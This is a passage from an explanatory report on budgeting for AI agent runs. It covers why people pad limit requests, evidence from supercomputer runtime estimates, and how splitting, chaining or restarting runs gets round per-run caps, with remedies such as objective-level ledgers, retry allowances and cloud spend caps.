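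The trial can also be part of the run. *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy for Speeding Up Traveling Salesperson* (2016) studies programs that look for the shortest route through a set of cities. The program makes several short attempts, each with a set share of the total time, and then continues the most promising one. An agent with a $5 budget could make four attempts at 25 cents each and spend the remaining $4 continuing the best one. The total stays fixed, but the harness needs a way to compare unfinished attempts, such as the number of tests each one passes.

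### Tasks with no history

Records of other kinds of tasks are a poor substitute for records of the same kind. When Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast without any examples of the kind of task it had to forecast, its average error during a run was 47 percent higher than that of the agents' own estimates. With ten examples of that kind, its error was 9 percent lower than the agents', and with 20 it was 15 percent lower.

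Until those examples exist, the operator can base the limit on what the company is willing to lose. Twenty runs at $5 each cost at most $100, apart from any overshoot. The operator can then see what the finished runs cost and how often runs stop at the limit because $5 is too little. The employee who submits the task may also have a useful estimate, but may have reasons to overstate it.

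## Why people ask for larger budgets than a task needs

Padding means asking for a larger limit than the task will probably need. It is a reasonable response to a limit that nobody can raise, because an employee who asks for too little loses the task. The extra budget often has no downside for the employee, since the harness charges only for what the run uses.

### The requester's choice

In the earlier example, 80 percent of runs cost $2, 15 percent cost $10 and 5 percent cost $60. Suppose a stopped task costs the employee who requested it $100, and the company charges that employee 15 cents for each dollar of the task's limit.

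| Limit requested | Chance of a stop | Average loss from stops | Charge for the limit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 20% | $20.00 | $0.30 | $20.30 |
| $10 | 5% | $5.00 | $1.50 | $6.50 |
| $60 | 0% | $0.00 | $9.00 | $9.00 |

The employee's best request is $10 with the charge and $60 without it. A $60 limit is almost ten times the average cost of a run, but raising the limit from $10 to $60 saves the employee $5 on average, so the increase is worthwhile whenever the charge is below 10 cents per dollar of limit.

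In general, the employee picks the limit *B* that minimises

*L* × P(*T* > *B*) + *cB*,

where *T* is what the run would cost without a limit, *L* is the employee's loss from a stop and *c* is the charge per dollar of limit. If *c* is zero and the employee doesn't know how expensive the task could get, the safest request is the highest figure the company allows.

Much of the incentive to ask for more than a task needs comes from the rule that the budget can't be raised during a run. If the employee could get an increase with a dollar's worth of effort, starting at $10 would add only 5 cents' worth of effort on average, so there would be little reason to ask for $60 instead.

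### When the larger limit is right

The company may want the larger limit too. It spends an average of $3.60 per run with a $10 limit and $6.10 with a $60 limit. If it also loses $100 when the limit stops a task, the larger limit adds $2.50 in spending per run but saves $5 in losses. The employee is then right to pad the request, and the 15-cent charge would discourage them from doing so.

Their interests differ if most of the $100 is personal embarrassment. If a stopped task costs the company only $20, the larger limit saves it just $1 per run, so the $10 limit is better for the company.

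These figures leave out stuck agents, which use up whatever limit they have. Each one costs the company $50 more under the larger limit. If the company loses $100 when a run is stopped, the larger limit is still worthwhile as long as fewer than about one run in 20 gets stuck.

A larger budget is most useful as insurance when use is uneven. *AgentCgroup* found that coding agents' peak memory use reached 15.4 times the average. A memory limit near the average would be too low for those peaks. The paper also found that resource needs varied 20-fold between tasks and 1.8-fold between runs of the same task.

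Some limits are only meant to stop rare accidents. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), the experimenters capped each agent process at about 5.7 gibibytes of memory, on a machine with 64, in case a program the agent had written used memory uncontrollably. They describe the cap as a safety measure, not an estimate of what the agents needed.

### Time requests on supercomputers

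The best evidence on padding comes from shared supercomputers. As with Slurm, the scheduler kills a job when it reaches the time its user requested. Jobs with short requests often start sooner, so padding a request can delay the job.

*Utilization, Predictability, Workloads, and User Runtime Estimates in Scheduling the IBM SP2* (Mu'alem and Feitelson, 2001) compared the time users requested with the time their jobs took, for about 175,000 jobs at three centres. Among jobs that ran for at least 90 seconds and ended normally, the share of requested time used was spread almost evenly from zero to 100 percent. A job with a two-hour request was about as likely to take 20 minutes as 100 minutes. Between 4 and 13 percent of jobs reached their limit. The paper concludes that users care much more about keeping a job from being stopped at its limit than about helping the scheduler.

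This explanation assumes that users could have given better estimates. Lee, Schwartzman and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Are User Runtime Estimates Inherently Inaccurate?* by rewarding accuracy and removing the threat that jobs would be killed for exceeding their estimates. About half the users improved their estimates, but average inaccuracy fell only from 61 to 57 percent. Lee reports these averages in the dissertation *On the user-scheduler relationship in high-performance computing* and rejects the idea that users typically pad their estimates.

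That goes a little too far, since the users who improved may well have been padding their estimates before. But the small change suggests that most of the error came from not knowing how long a job would take. Habit may contribute too. *Backfilling Using System-Generated Predictions Rather Than User Runtime Estimates*, by Tsafrir, Etsion and Feitelson, reports that 90 percent of jobs use the same 20 runtime estimates, because people choose round figures such as one hour.

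More recent records suggest that people request less time when a larger request puts them at a disadvantage. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (Cochard and Simon, 2026) describes 44.7 million jobs at a French physics centre, where half the jobs waited less than 17 seconds to start. Completed jobs used a median of about 10 percent of their requested time, and only 1.2 percent of all jobs ran out of time.

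Waits were much longer on the Princeton cluster studied in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026). The median wait was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one graphics processor and two days for jobs that needed several. Thirty-four percent of jobs reached their time limit, and some were meant to, such as those that save their progress and continue later. But many other users asked for far more time than their jobs needed.

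The two centres differ in many other ways, so waiting times may not explain the contrast. Xu, Papka and Lan (2026) report in *SafeWall* that jobs on Theta, a US supercomputer, used a median of 36.5 percent of their requested time, even though the median wait was only 1.4 minutes.

### Slack in company budgets

Company managers may also pad their budgets because they can use the surplus. In 1985 Rick Antle and Gary Eppen modelled a manager who knows what a project will cost and an owner who doesn't. The manager benefits from any excess funding, which economists call slack.

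Suppose a project is worth $11 to the owner and is equally likely to cost $2, $6 or $10. The owner can offer a fixed amount, and the manager accepts if it covers the cost:

- Offering $10 always gets the project done but leaves the owner only $1.
- Offering $6 gets it done two times in three and leaves $5 each time, an average of $3.33.
- Offering $2 gets it done one time in three and leaves $9, an average of $3.

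The owner does best by offering $6. The manager of a $2 project then keeps $4 of slack, while a $10 project goes unfunded even though it is worth $11. In Antle and Eppen's model, too, the owner tolerates some slack and turns down some worthwhile projects.

Padding an AI agent's budget is less wasteful because unspent money normally stays with the company. But with a higher limit, the agent can spend the surplus on more tokens for a task it is failing. When sub-agents receive shares of one budget, padding one share leaves less for the others.

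### Limits in tests of AI agents

No published study seems to have measured how much employees pad budgets for AI agents. The available figures come from researchers who set limits for their own experiments, so they show how some limits worked but not how people behave when they have to request a budget.

*AGIBenchmark* (2026) planned to calibrate its limits on trial runs, but cancelled this and chose the highest token and call limits on its list. It then raised two output limits further because even the highest options had cut off successful work. Generous limits made sense because they would be frozen once testing began.

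*DetourBench* (2026) gives agents a tight limit of 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest solution needs, so a task that can be done in 12 steps has a limit of 18. The limit stays fixed during an attempt. Of 99 failures, 95 used up the budget, and the failed attempts ended a median of three steps from the goal. Fewer than 8 percent of the steps in those attempts were invalid or repeated. *DetourBench* didn't test other multipliers, so it's unknown how many of the failed attempts would have succeeded with a few more steps, but an employee who saw these results would have good reason to ask for a larger budget.

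### What a loose limit still protects against

In the three-cost example, a $60 limit never stops an ordinary run and still stops an endless one, but a $2 task that gets stuck can cost 30 times what it should. If a fault affects 1,000 runs, the company can lose $60,000, compared with $10,000 under a $10 limit.

Even a heavily padded spending limit can prevent a disaster. If the accounting agent had needed $5 and its owner had set the limit at $500, the limit would still have saved about 99 percent of the bill. Padding is more dangerous in limits on actions and permissions, because one extra deletion or access to one unnecessary outside address can do serious damage.

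An operator can measure how loose a limit is by its ratio to median use and by the share of runs it stops. In the example, a $60 limit is 30 times median use and stops no runs, while a $10 limit is 5 times median use and stops 5 percent of runs. The ratio shows how much a typical task could overspend if it got stuck. Estimating the share of stopped runs takes a large sample, because even with no stops in 100 runs, the true rate could be about 3 percent.

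Average use can be far below a limit that still stops some tasks. In *SCUBA* (2025), which tests agents on Salesforce's business software, some agents' average costs were far below the per-task limit because many tasks were short. But success rates rose when the limit was raised between runs, so the lower limit must have been stopping some of the longer tasks.

How loose a budget is also depends on the model. *WorldLeague* (2026) tests models on physical tasks, and 201 of its 480 attempts ended at the limit. When models wrongly declared a task finished, Gemini had used a median of 19 percent of its budget and DeepSeek 96 percent. Operators should therefore calculate both figures separately for each model and kind of task.

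The share of stopped runs doesn't show whether the stops were useful, because some of those runs were stuck in retry loops and others were a few steps from the goal and usually should have continued. An operator can check by rerunning a sample of stopped tasks with a much higher limit and counting how many finish. If few do, raising the limit would mostly increase spending on runs that fail anyway.

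### Limits set from records

The company can remove the incentive to pad budgets by setting the limit itself for each kind of task. *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) set a limit of 30 model calls for tasks in a simple simulated world, because the success rate improved little beyond that.

The best limit varies by task. *SceneActBench* (2026) compared limits of 10 and 150 steps for work in three-dimensional scenes. The higher limit raised scores on camera tasks by an average of 51 points but changed scores on tasks with articulated objects by at most about six. If each category of task has its own limit and employees choose their task's category, they can pad their budgets by choosing one with a higher limit.

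A forecast needs a safety margin before it can serve as a limit. Xu and colleagues trained a program to forecast running times on the Theta supercomputer. Its forecasts were accurate, but using them directly as limits would have stopped 48 percent of jobs, because those jobs ran slightly longer than forecast. Their method, SafeWall, adds a margin large enough to cover 90 percent of past overruns. This cut the share of stopped jobs to 4.3 percent.

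SafeWall also adjusts the margin for each user:

margin = [*n*/(*n* + 10)] × user's margin + [10/(*n* + 10)] × overall margin,

where *n* is the number of that user's past jobs that ran longer than forecast. A company could do the same for kinds of agent task. If one kind has 30 past overruns and needs a $4 margin, while the company as a whole needs $2, the formula gives $3.50. A new kind of task would start with the company's $2.

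A simpler rule, adding 20 percent to every forecast, stopped only 1.1 percent of jobs, but its limits were on average six times as far from the actual times. Agents' costs are harder to forecast than the times these jobs take, so agents' budgets would need larger margins.

Another option is to keep the employee's request and trim only extreme cases. *Evaluating Runtime Prediction and Conservative Walltime Policies in HPC Systems* (Romero-Ugalde, Faqir-Rhazoui and colleagues, 2026) tested this on records of 35 million jobs from two supercomputers. The rule halves any request that is more than ten times the forecast and leaves the rest unchanged. For unfamiliar jobs, it first raises the forecast by 50%.

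The rule would have removed 20 to 26 percent of the excess time and stopped fewer than 1 percent of jobs. On one of the machines, cutting every request by a fifth would have removed 26 percent of the excess but stopped 8 percent of jobs. However, these tests used requests that people had made before the rule existed, and employees who know that the company halves large requests can ask for twice as much.

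### Charging for headroom

A charge discourages large requests only if the employee notices it. If the money comes out of a department's general budget, the employee still has little reason to ask for less.

The company also has to decide how much to charge for each dollar of limit. If 1 percent of runs get stuck and use their whole limit, each extra dollar of limit costs the company about a cent on average, plus the cost of keeping any necessary credit available. Charging one cent per dollar wouldn't change the employee's $60 request, because the last $50 would cost 50 cents and save the employee $5. A 15-cent charge would reduce the request, but it would also discourage padding that the company should want.

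Reducing what employees lose when a run stops may work better. If the harness saves the finished work and managers don't blame employees for the stop, an employee's loss might fall from $100 to $20. The last $50 of budget would then save the employee only $1, so a charge above 2 cents per dollar would bring the request down to $10.

The company can also plan its spending using a figure other than the limit. Tsafrir and colleagues recommend this for supercomputers. The user's request would still determine when a job is killed, but the scheduler would plan with its own forecast. In the three-cost example, 100 runs with $60 limits could cost up to $6,000 in total, but the average total is $610. If the runs' costs are independent, a total two standard deviations above that average is about $860.

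The French physics centre similarly promises about 30 percent more memory than its machines have, because users overstate their needs. In the rare cases when memory runs short, it stops some jobs and reruns them later. For agents, a company could set a shared hard limit of $1,000 on the 100 runs, in case the same fault affects many of them at once. But the faulty runs could then use up the money that the other runs need.

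### Rewarding accurate forecasts

In 1976 the economist Martin Weitzman analysed a Soviet bonus scheme that rewarded factory managers for setting ambitious but realistic targets. A company could adapt it to costs. The employee forecasts a cost *x*, the run actually costs *T*, and the employee's charge is

- *bx* − *a*(*x* − *T*) if *T* is at most *x*,
- *bx* + *g*(*T* − *x*) if *T* is more than *x*,

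with 0 < *a* < *b* < *g*. A high forecast costs more at the start, and the employee gets only part of that back if the run is cheap. A low forecast leads to a larger charge if the run is expensive. The employee's best forecast is the amount that a run stays within with probability

(*g* − *b*)/(*g* − *a*).

For example, rates of 10, 14 and 50 cents give a probability of 90 percent. In the three-cost example, the employee would forecast $10, because the average charge would be $2.01, compared with $2.33 for a $2 forecast and $3.01 for a $60 forecast. The employee never gains by wasting money to match the forecast, because every dollar saved reduces the charge.

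This doesn't work if the forecast is also the hard limit. The harness would stop the run at *x*, so nobody would learn how much more it needed, and the employee would again pad the forecast to avoid a stop. The company should set the limit separately, from past runs, and use the forecast for planning. The supercomputer survey also suggests that a reward would improve forecasts only modestly, since it can make people report what they know but can't make them better at predicting.

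### Releasing the budget in stages

An employee could get a $60 limit in stages of $2, $8 and $50, all fixed before the run. After each stage, the harness pauses and releases the next amount only if the work passes a check. A run that gets stuck early may waste as little as $2.

In the three-cost example, 20 percent of ordinary runs need the first check and 5 percent also need the second, which averages one check for every four runs. If each check takes $5 of an engineer's time, that adds $1.25 per run. Catching a stuck agent at the first check saves $58, so the checks save money overall if more than about 2 percent of runs get stuck. Automatic tests would be cheaper and wouldn't leave an overnight run waiting for someone to arrive.

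Giving each part of a task its own budget can increase padding. Suppose a task has four parts that cost $3 each on average, with a standard deviation of $1. If each part gets two standard deviations of headroom, each limit is $5 and the total is $20. If the costs are independent, low costs in one part tend to offset high costs in another, so two standard deviations of headroom on the whole task gives a limit of only $16. As with sub-agents, the operator can set both limits, $5 for each part and $16 for the run.

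## Splitting, chaining and restarting tasks to get a fresh budget

An employee can also get more money for a task without asking for a larger limit by running it more than once. If each run has a $10 limit, three runs can cost $30. In general, *N* runs with a limit of *B* each can cost at most *N* × *B*, apart from overshoot, so a limit on each run caps the total only if something also limits the number of runs. Software that retries a failing task indefinitely can spend any amount, even if no run exceeds $10.

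A task can spread over several runs in three ways:

- Splitting means dividing the task into parts beforehand and giving each part its own run.
- Chaining means continuing a stopped run's work in a new run, usually from saved files.
- Restarting means beginning the same task again from scratch.

### Who starts the extra runs

People sometimes split a task to stay under a threshold. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for any run above $10. An employee with a $40 job could submit it as four $10 parts, and the manager would never see it. The employee may be avoiding the manager, or may just prefer to do one part at a time.

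Several programs may each retry a task automatically, and their retries multiply even if each developer chose a modest limit. If the harness tries a task three times, the job scheduler runs the harness up to three times, and a monitoring script submits the job up to three times, one task can lead to 27 runs and a bill of $270.

An agent can start new runs if it has access to a scheduler or to the operator's account. Unlike sub-agents, these runs fall outside the original run and its ledger. If every run starts two more, each with a fresh $10, there will be 2,047 runs after ten rounds, with up to $20,470 to spend. An instruction to schedule any necessary follow-up work could be enough to cause this, even if the agent isn't trying to get more money.

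### What current products treat as a new run

Docker's software adds up spending across a whole session. Docker explains that a 50-cent limit would not be a ceiling if the user could spend it again with every message. But each new session starts with a fresh budget, so a user who can open one session after another can still spend more than the limit in total.

Anthropic's saved deployments can start sessions on a schedule. According to Anthropic's *Scheduled deployments*, the platform copies the deployment's cap onto each session, so a $20 cap allows about $20 per run, and a weekly scan could cost about $1,040 a year. In Anthropic's example, the schedule "0 20 * * 5" means Fridays at 8 p.m. Replacing the first 0 with an asterisk would schedule a run every minute from 8:00 to 8:59 p.m. Those 60 runs could spend $1,200 without any of them exceeding its cap.

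Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes saved Claude Code tasks that can start on a schedule, when another program requests them, or when something happens on GitHub. If outsiders can trigger these tasks, they influence how many runs the company pays for.

Anthropic's advisory task budget covers even less, only a single turn, which is everything Claude does in response to one user message. The next message starts a fresh budget, even if it is only "Continue." The new budget may start partly used because Anthropic currently counts text from earlier turns that remains in the transcript.

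### Deciding which runs belong together

To limit the total, a company needs a rule for which runs to add together. Banks, government buyers and privacy researchers have had to write similar rules.

US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that the cash paid in, or the cash taken out, exceeds $10,000 in one business day. The bank's domestic branches count as one institution, and a weekend deposit counts towards the next business day. If a customer deposits $6,000 on Saturday and another $6,000 on Monday, the bank must therefore report them, but it needn't if the deposits are on Monday and Tuesday.

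A separate law, the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, makes it a crime to arrange transactions to evade the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another law or the conduct is part of a pattern of illegal activity worth more than $100,000 in a year. This law has no one-day window, so the Monday and Tuesday deposits are a crime if the customer divided the cash to avoid a report, but legal if a shop was just banking each day's takings.

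The reporting rule also depends on what the bank knows. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, considered a customer who sent cash through one outlet of a money-transfer business and later that day gave another outlet $7,000 to wire to the same person. Neither outlet knew about the other payment, but the licensed company behind them knew about both. Spending limits likewise depend on a shared record, as Microsoft's duplicated budget showed.

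US government buyers can use simpler procedures for small purchases, and the U.S. Code prohibits them from dividing a large purchase to qualify. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Policy* (2025) bars officials from breaking down a requirement "merely to" get under a threshold. The rewritten *Part 13—Simplified Acquisition Procedures* (2025) shortens this rule but keeps the ban.

The US Army's guidance on purchase cards, *Split Purchases*, has a more concrete test: whether the cardholder knew the total requirement at the first purchase. In one example, a cardholder buys $6,000 of goods on Monday and $5,000 more from the same seller on Wednesday, for the same customer. This is not a split purchase because the second request arrived after the first order. Cardholders under one supervisor can't divide a known requirement among themselves, and a monthly service counts at its known yearly total.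 The guidance advises cardholders to ask a lawyer when they are unsure.

Privacy researchers avoid questions about what people knew or intended. Differential privacy is a method for answering statistical questions about a group without revealing much about any one person. Software adds random noise to each answer, but each answer still causes some privacy loss, written ε. In the simplest accounting, the losses add up:

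ε(total) = ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε*ₖ*.

*Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) studies analysts who decide what to ask next, and how much privacy to use, after seeing earlier answers. If an analyst keeps asking until an answer passes some threshold, the number of questions isn't known in advance, so the total privacy loss has no limit. Retrying an agent until it succeeds has the same problem. The paper defines an odometer, which tracks the loss so far, and a filter, which starts with a fixed total and halts the analysis before the loss exceeds it. If the total is 1 and each question uses 0.1, the filter allows ten questions, however they are divided among projects.

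More refined formulas give a total that grows more slowly than the number of questions. Rogers and colleagues prove that software can't simply apply these formulas to a running record when the analyst chooses the losses along the way. Simple addition remains valid in that case, and *DDUO* (2021) notes that the flexibility doesn't worsen the bound. Money also adds up exactly, so a spending ledger can use simple addition even when the number of runs isn't known in advance.

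A fixed budget does not limit the total if it renews. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, found that Apple's software limited the privacy loss from each piece of data to 1 or 2, but allowed a total loss of up to 16 a day across four kinds of data. Because this allowance renewed daily with no lifetime limit, the possible loss after a year was 5,840. Similarly, a company that runs an agent every night with a $10 limit per run has no limit on its total spending.

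A company could adapt any of these tests to agent runs, but each has a weakness.

| Test | Runs that would count together | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cash reports | All runs by one person in a day | Unrelated work counts, and waiting a day resets the total |
| Structuring law | Runs that someone divided to avoid the limit | The records don't show anyone's purpose |
| Split purchases | Runs whose total cost someone knew at the start | It misses follow-on runs that nobody planned |
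| Privacy filter | All runs that draw on the same account | Unrelated tasks compete for the same money |

The split-purchase test is an especially poor fit for agent work, because the cost is hard to forecast. An employee whose $10 run stops early can honestly say nobody knew the task would need $25. The test would catch a planned split but allow a long chain of follow-on runs.

### A ledger for the whole objective

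The most direct repair is to give the objective its own fixed total and make every run draw on it. Let *O* be the total for the objective, *B* the usual limit per run and *S*ⱼ the amount that run *j* spent. The limit for run *k* is then

*B*ₖ = min(*B*, *O* − (*S*₁ + … + *S*ₖ₋₁)).

With $25 for the objective and $10 per run, two runs that spend their full limit leave $5 for a third, and if the third spends that, a fourth can't start. The total stays at $25 however many runs the employee divides the work into. If runs overlap, the harness has to reserve each run's full limit at launch and return whatever the run doesn't use, as it does for sub-agents. The ledger should also carry over action counts between runs, since otherwise an agent that may delete one record per run can delete ten in ten runs.

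This works only if a new objective is harder to create than a new run. If the company identifies objectives by ticket number and anyone can open a ticket, an employee or an agent can open one to get another $25. The company could have someone else approve each new objective, or charge spending to the person responsible. A new identity is harder to get than a new ticket number, but one person may have a dozen unrelated tasks, and a colleague could submit the rest of the work. The company could also set a total for the team, as the Army's rule about cardholders under one supervisor suggests. It can charge a scheduled run to whoever created the schedule.

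A follow-on run can also start with the budget the previous run left unused. Anthropic's advisory task budget has a field for this, which developers use when their own software shortens the transcript partway through a task. In Anthropic's example, a task with 128,000 tokens has used 45,000, so the countdown continues from 83,000. If the developer leaves the field empty, the countdown restarts at the full amount. For a hard limit, the harness should take the balance from the ledger, not from the program that requests the new run.

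Inheritance works well for runs that an agent launches, because the software can record which run started which. It doesn't help when an employee submits the same task again the next morning as if it were new.

### Retry allowances and waiting periods

A simpler repair is to fix the number of retries before the first attempt. With *r* retries, the task can cost at most (*r* + 1) × *B*. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of stopping at its limit, and the software retries only after such a stop, the average number of attempts is

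1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ʳ.

If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of failing, a task with two retries takes 1.24 attempts on average, so the retries add little to the cost of an ordinary task. A task that always fails uses all three attempts and costs $30. All the programs that retry the task must share one retry limit, or three layers of three attempts will again produce 27 runs.

The retry software should also check why the run ended. A lost connection is a good reason to try again, but a run that used its whole budget may do the same next time. Docker records a budget stop separately from an error or a normal finish, so this check is easy to program. Similarly, if a rate limit prevents a session from starting, Anthropic's scheduler waits until the next scheduled time. It also doesn't make up for runs missed while the deployment was paused, so a week's pause doesn't end in a burst of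 delayed runs.

A waiting period limits how quickly runs can follow each other. Alongside its new spending limits, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lets customers buy only one internet domain every 24 hours. If a company allowed one $10 run a day for each objective, a stuck task could cost at most $300 in 30 days, and someone would have time to notice. But the total would keep growing, as it did with Apple's daily allowance, and an employee with urgent work would have to wait. Waiting periods therefore suit unattended, scheduled runs better than work that somebody needs the same day.

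### Monthly caps from AWS and Google Cloud

A monthly cap on all spending doesn't require anyone to decide which runs belong together. Avilla recommends combining session budgets with wider limits like this, because a session budget covers only one run. In 2026 AWS and Google Cloud introduced monthly caps that stop usage instead of just sending an alert. Both caps cover less than an account, although people often describe them as account-level.

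| | AWS | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Release | September 2026, to a limited number of customers | July 2026, as a public preview |
| What one cap covers | One project | One service within one project |
| What stops at the cap | All the project's resources | New use of that service |
| How work resumes | The owner raises the limit | Someone lifts the cap, or a new month begins |

Splitting work across projects can also get around these caps. Ten Google Cloud projects with a $500 cap each can spend $5,000 in total, and according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, customers can't set one cap across several projects or services. The count also resets on the first day of each month, so a project could spend $500 on 31 January and another $500 on 1 February. A company that keeps its own ledger can avoid this by counting spending over the last 30 days instead of the calendar month.

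The caps can also take effect late. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, reports that they trigger within minutes for AI services, and customers still pay for any usage in the meantime. The accounting agent that ran up about $50,000 in under an hour was spending more than $800 a minute, so a five-minute delay would have cost over $4,000.

Neither cap is a fixed budget. An AWS project owner can raise or remove the limit at any time. On Google Cloud, an authorised user can lift a cap with one click, after which it won't trigger again that month unless someone increases the amount. Both caps are still useful against runaway agents, provided the agents don't have permission to change them.

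Stopping a whole project can do more damage than stopping a run. AWS deletes a paused project's data if the owner does nothing for 90 days. Customers can choose to have their most expensive resources paused about four days before the limit. AWS cannot pause the charges for some AI models that customers have trained on their own data, so it deletes the trained model and the customer has to train it again. AWS also sets a minimum for the limit, from $20 up to the previous month's spending, so that normal use is unlikely to reach it. An owner may therefore be unable to set a tight limit just after an expensive month.

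Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, argues in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (2026) that caps like these should be the default. Willison says that coding agents make it very easy to start services that charge by use, and that a warning email sent at midnight doesn't help someone who is asleep. Customers could remove the cap, but only by ticking a prominent box that makes them responsible for the charges. AWS and Google Cloud currently apply no cap until the customer sets one.

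One objection is that businesses don't want their services to fail because of a budget. Willison expects most of them would prefer errors to a surprise bill of more than $10,000, but offers no survey or usage data. His argument is convincing for personal projects and experiments, the main uses AWS designed its limits for, but weaker for an online shop that reaches its cap on its busiest day, because the lost sales could exceed the bill. A default matters most to people who never look at the setting, who are probably the least likely to notice a runaway service. A company that runs both a shop and a group of agents can put the agents in a separate project, so that the shop stays open if the agents reach their cap.

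### When dividing the work is good practice

Several small runs often cost less than one large run, because each starts with a short transcript. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the transcript and input costs $5 per million tokens, the input for one run of 100 steps costs about $50, while the input for ten runs of ten steps costs $5.50. If each of the ten runs also begins with a 10,000-token summary of the earlier work, the total is $10.50. Someone can also check the results between runs, and a run that is stopped early loses less work.

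Dividing the job this way keeps every run under a $10 limit and cuts the bill by about four-fifths, but an employee who only wants to avoid asking for approval could produce exactly the same records. The right question, as the word "merely" in the procurement rule suggests, is whether the employee would have divided the work the same way without a limit, but nobody can observe that. Parts that each cost just under the limit look suspicious, though the employee may only have planned the work to fit. Starting a new run minutes after a stop may be evasion, or a sensible way to complete a nearly finished task.

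Punishing apparent splits would therefore be a mistake, because employees would submit long runs and ask for large limits, which cost more and give the company less chance to inspect the work. If the company sets one total budget for the whole objective, employees can still save money with small runs but get no extra money by making more of them, so the company rarely has to ask why they divided the work.

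When that total runs out, someone still has to decide whether to approve another one for the same objective. As in the $9 example, paying to finish can look worthwhile even if the whole job was not. But the person deciding now has records from several runs of what the work has cost and how much of it is complete, so they don't have to rely on the agent's own estimate.
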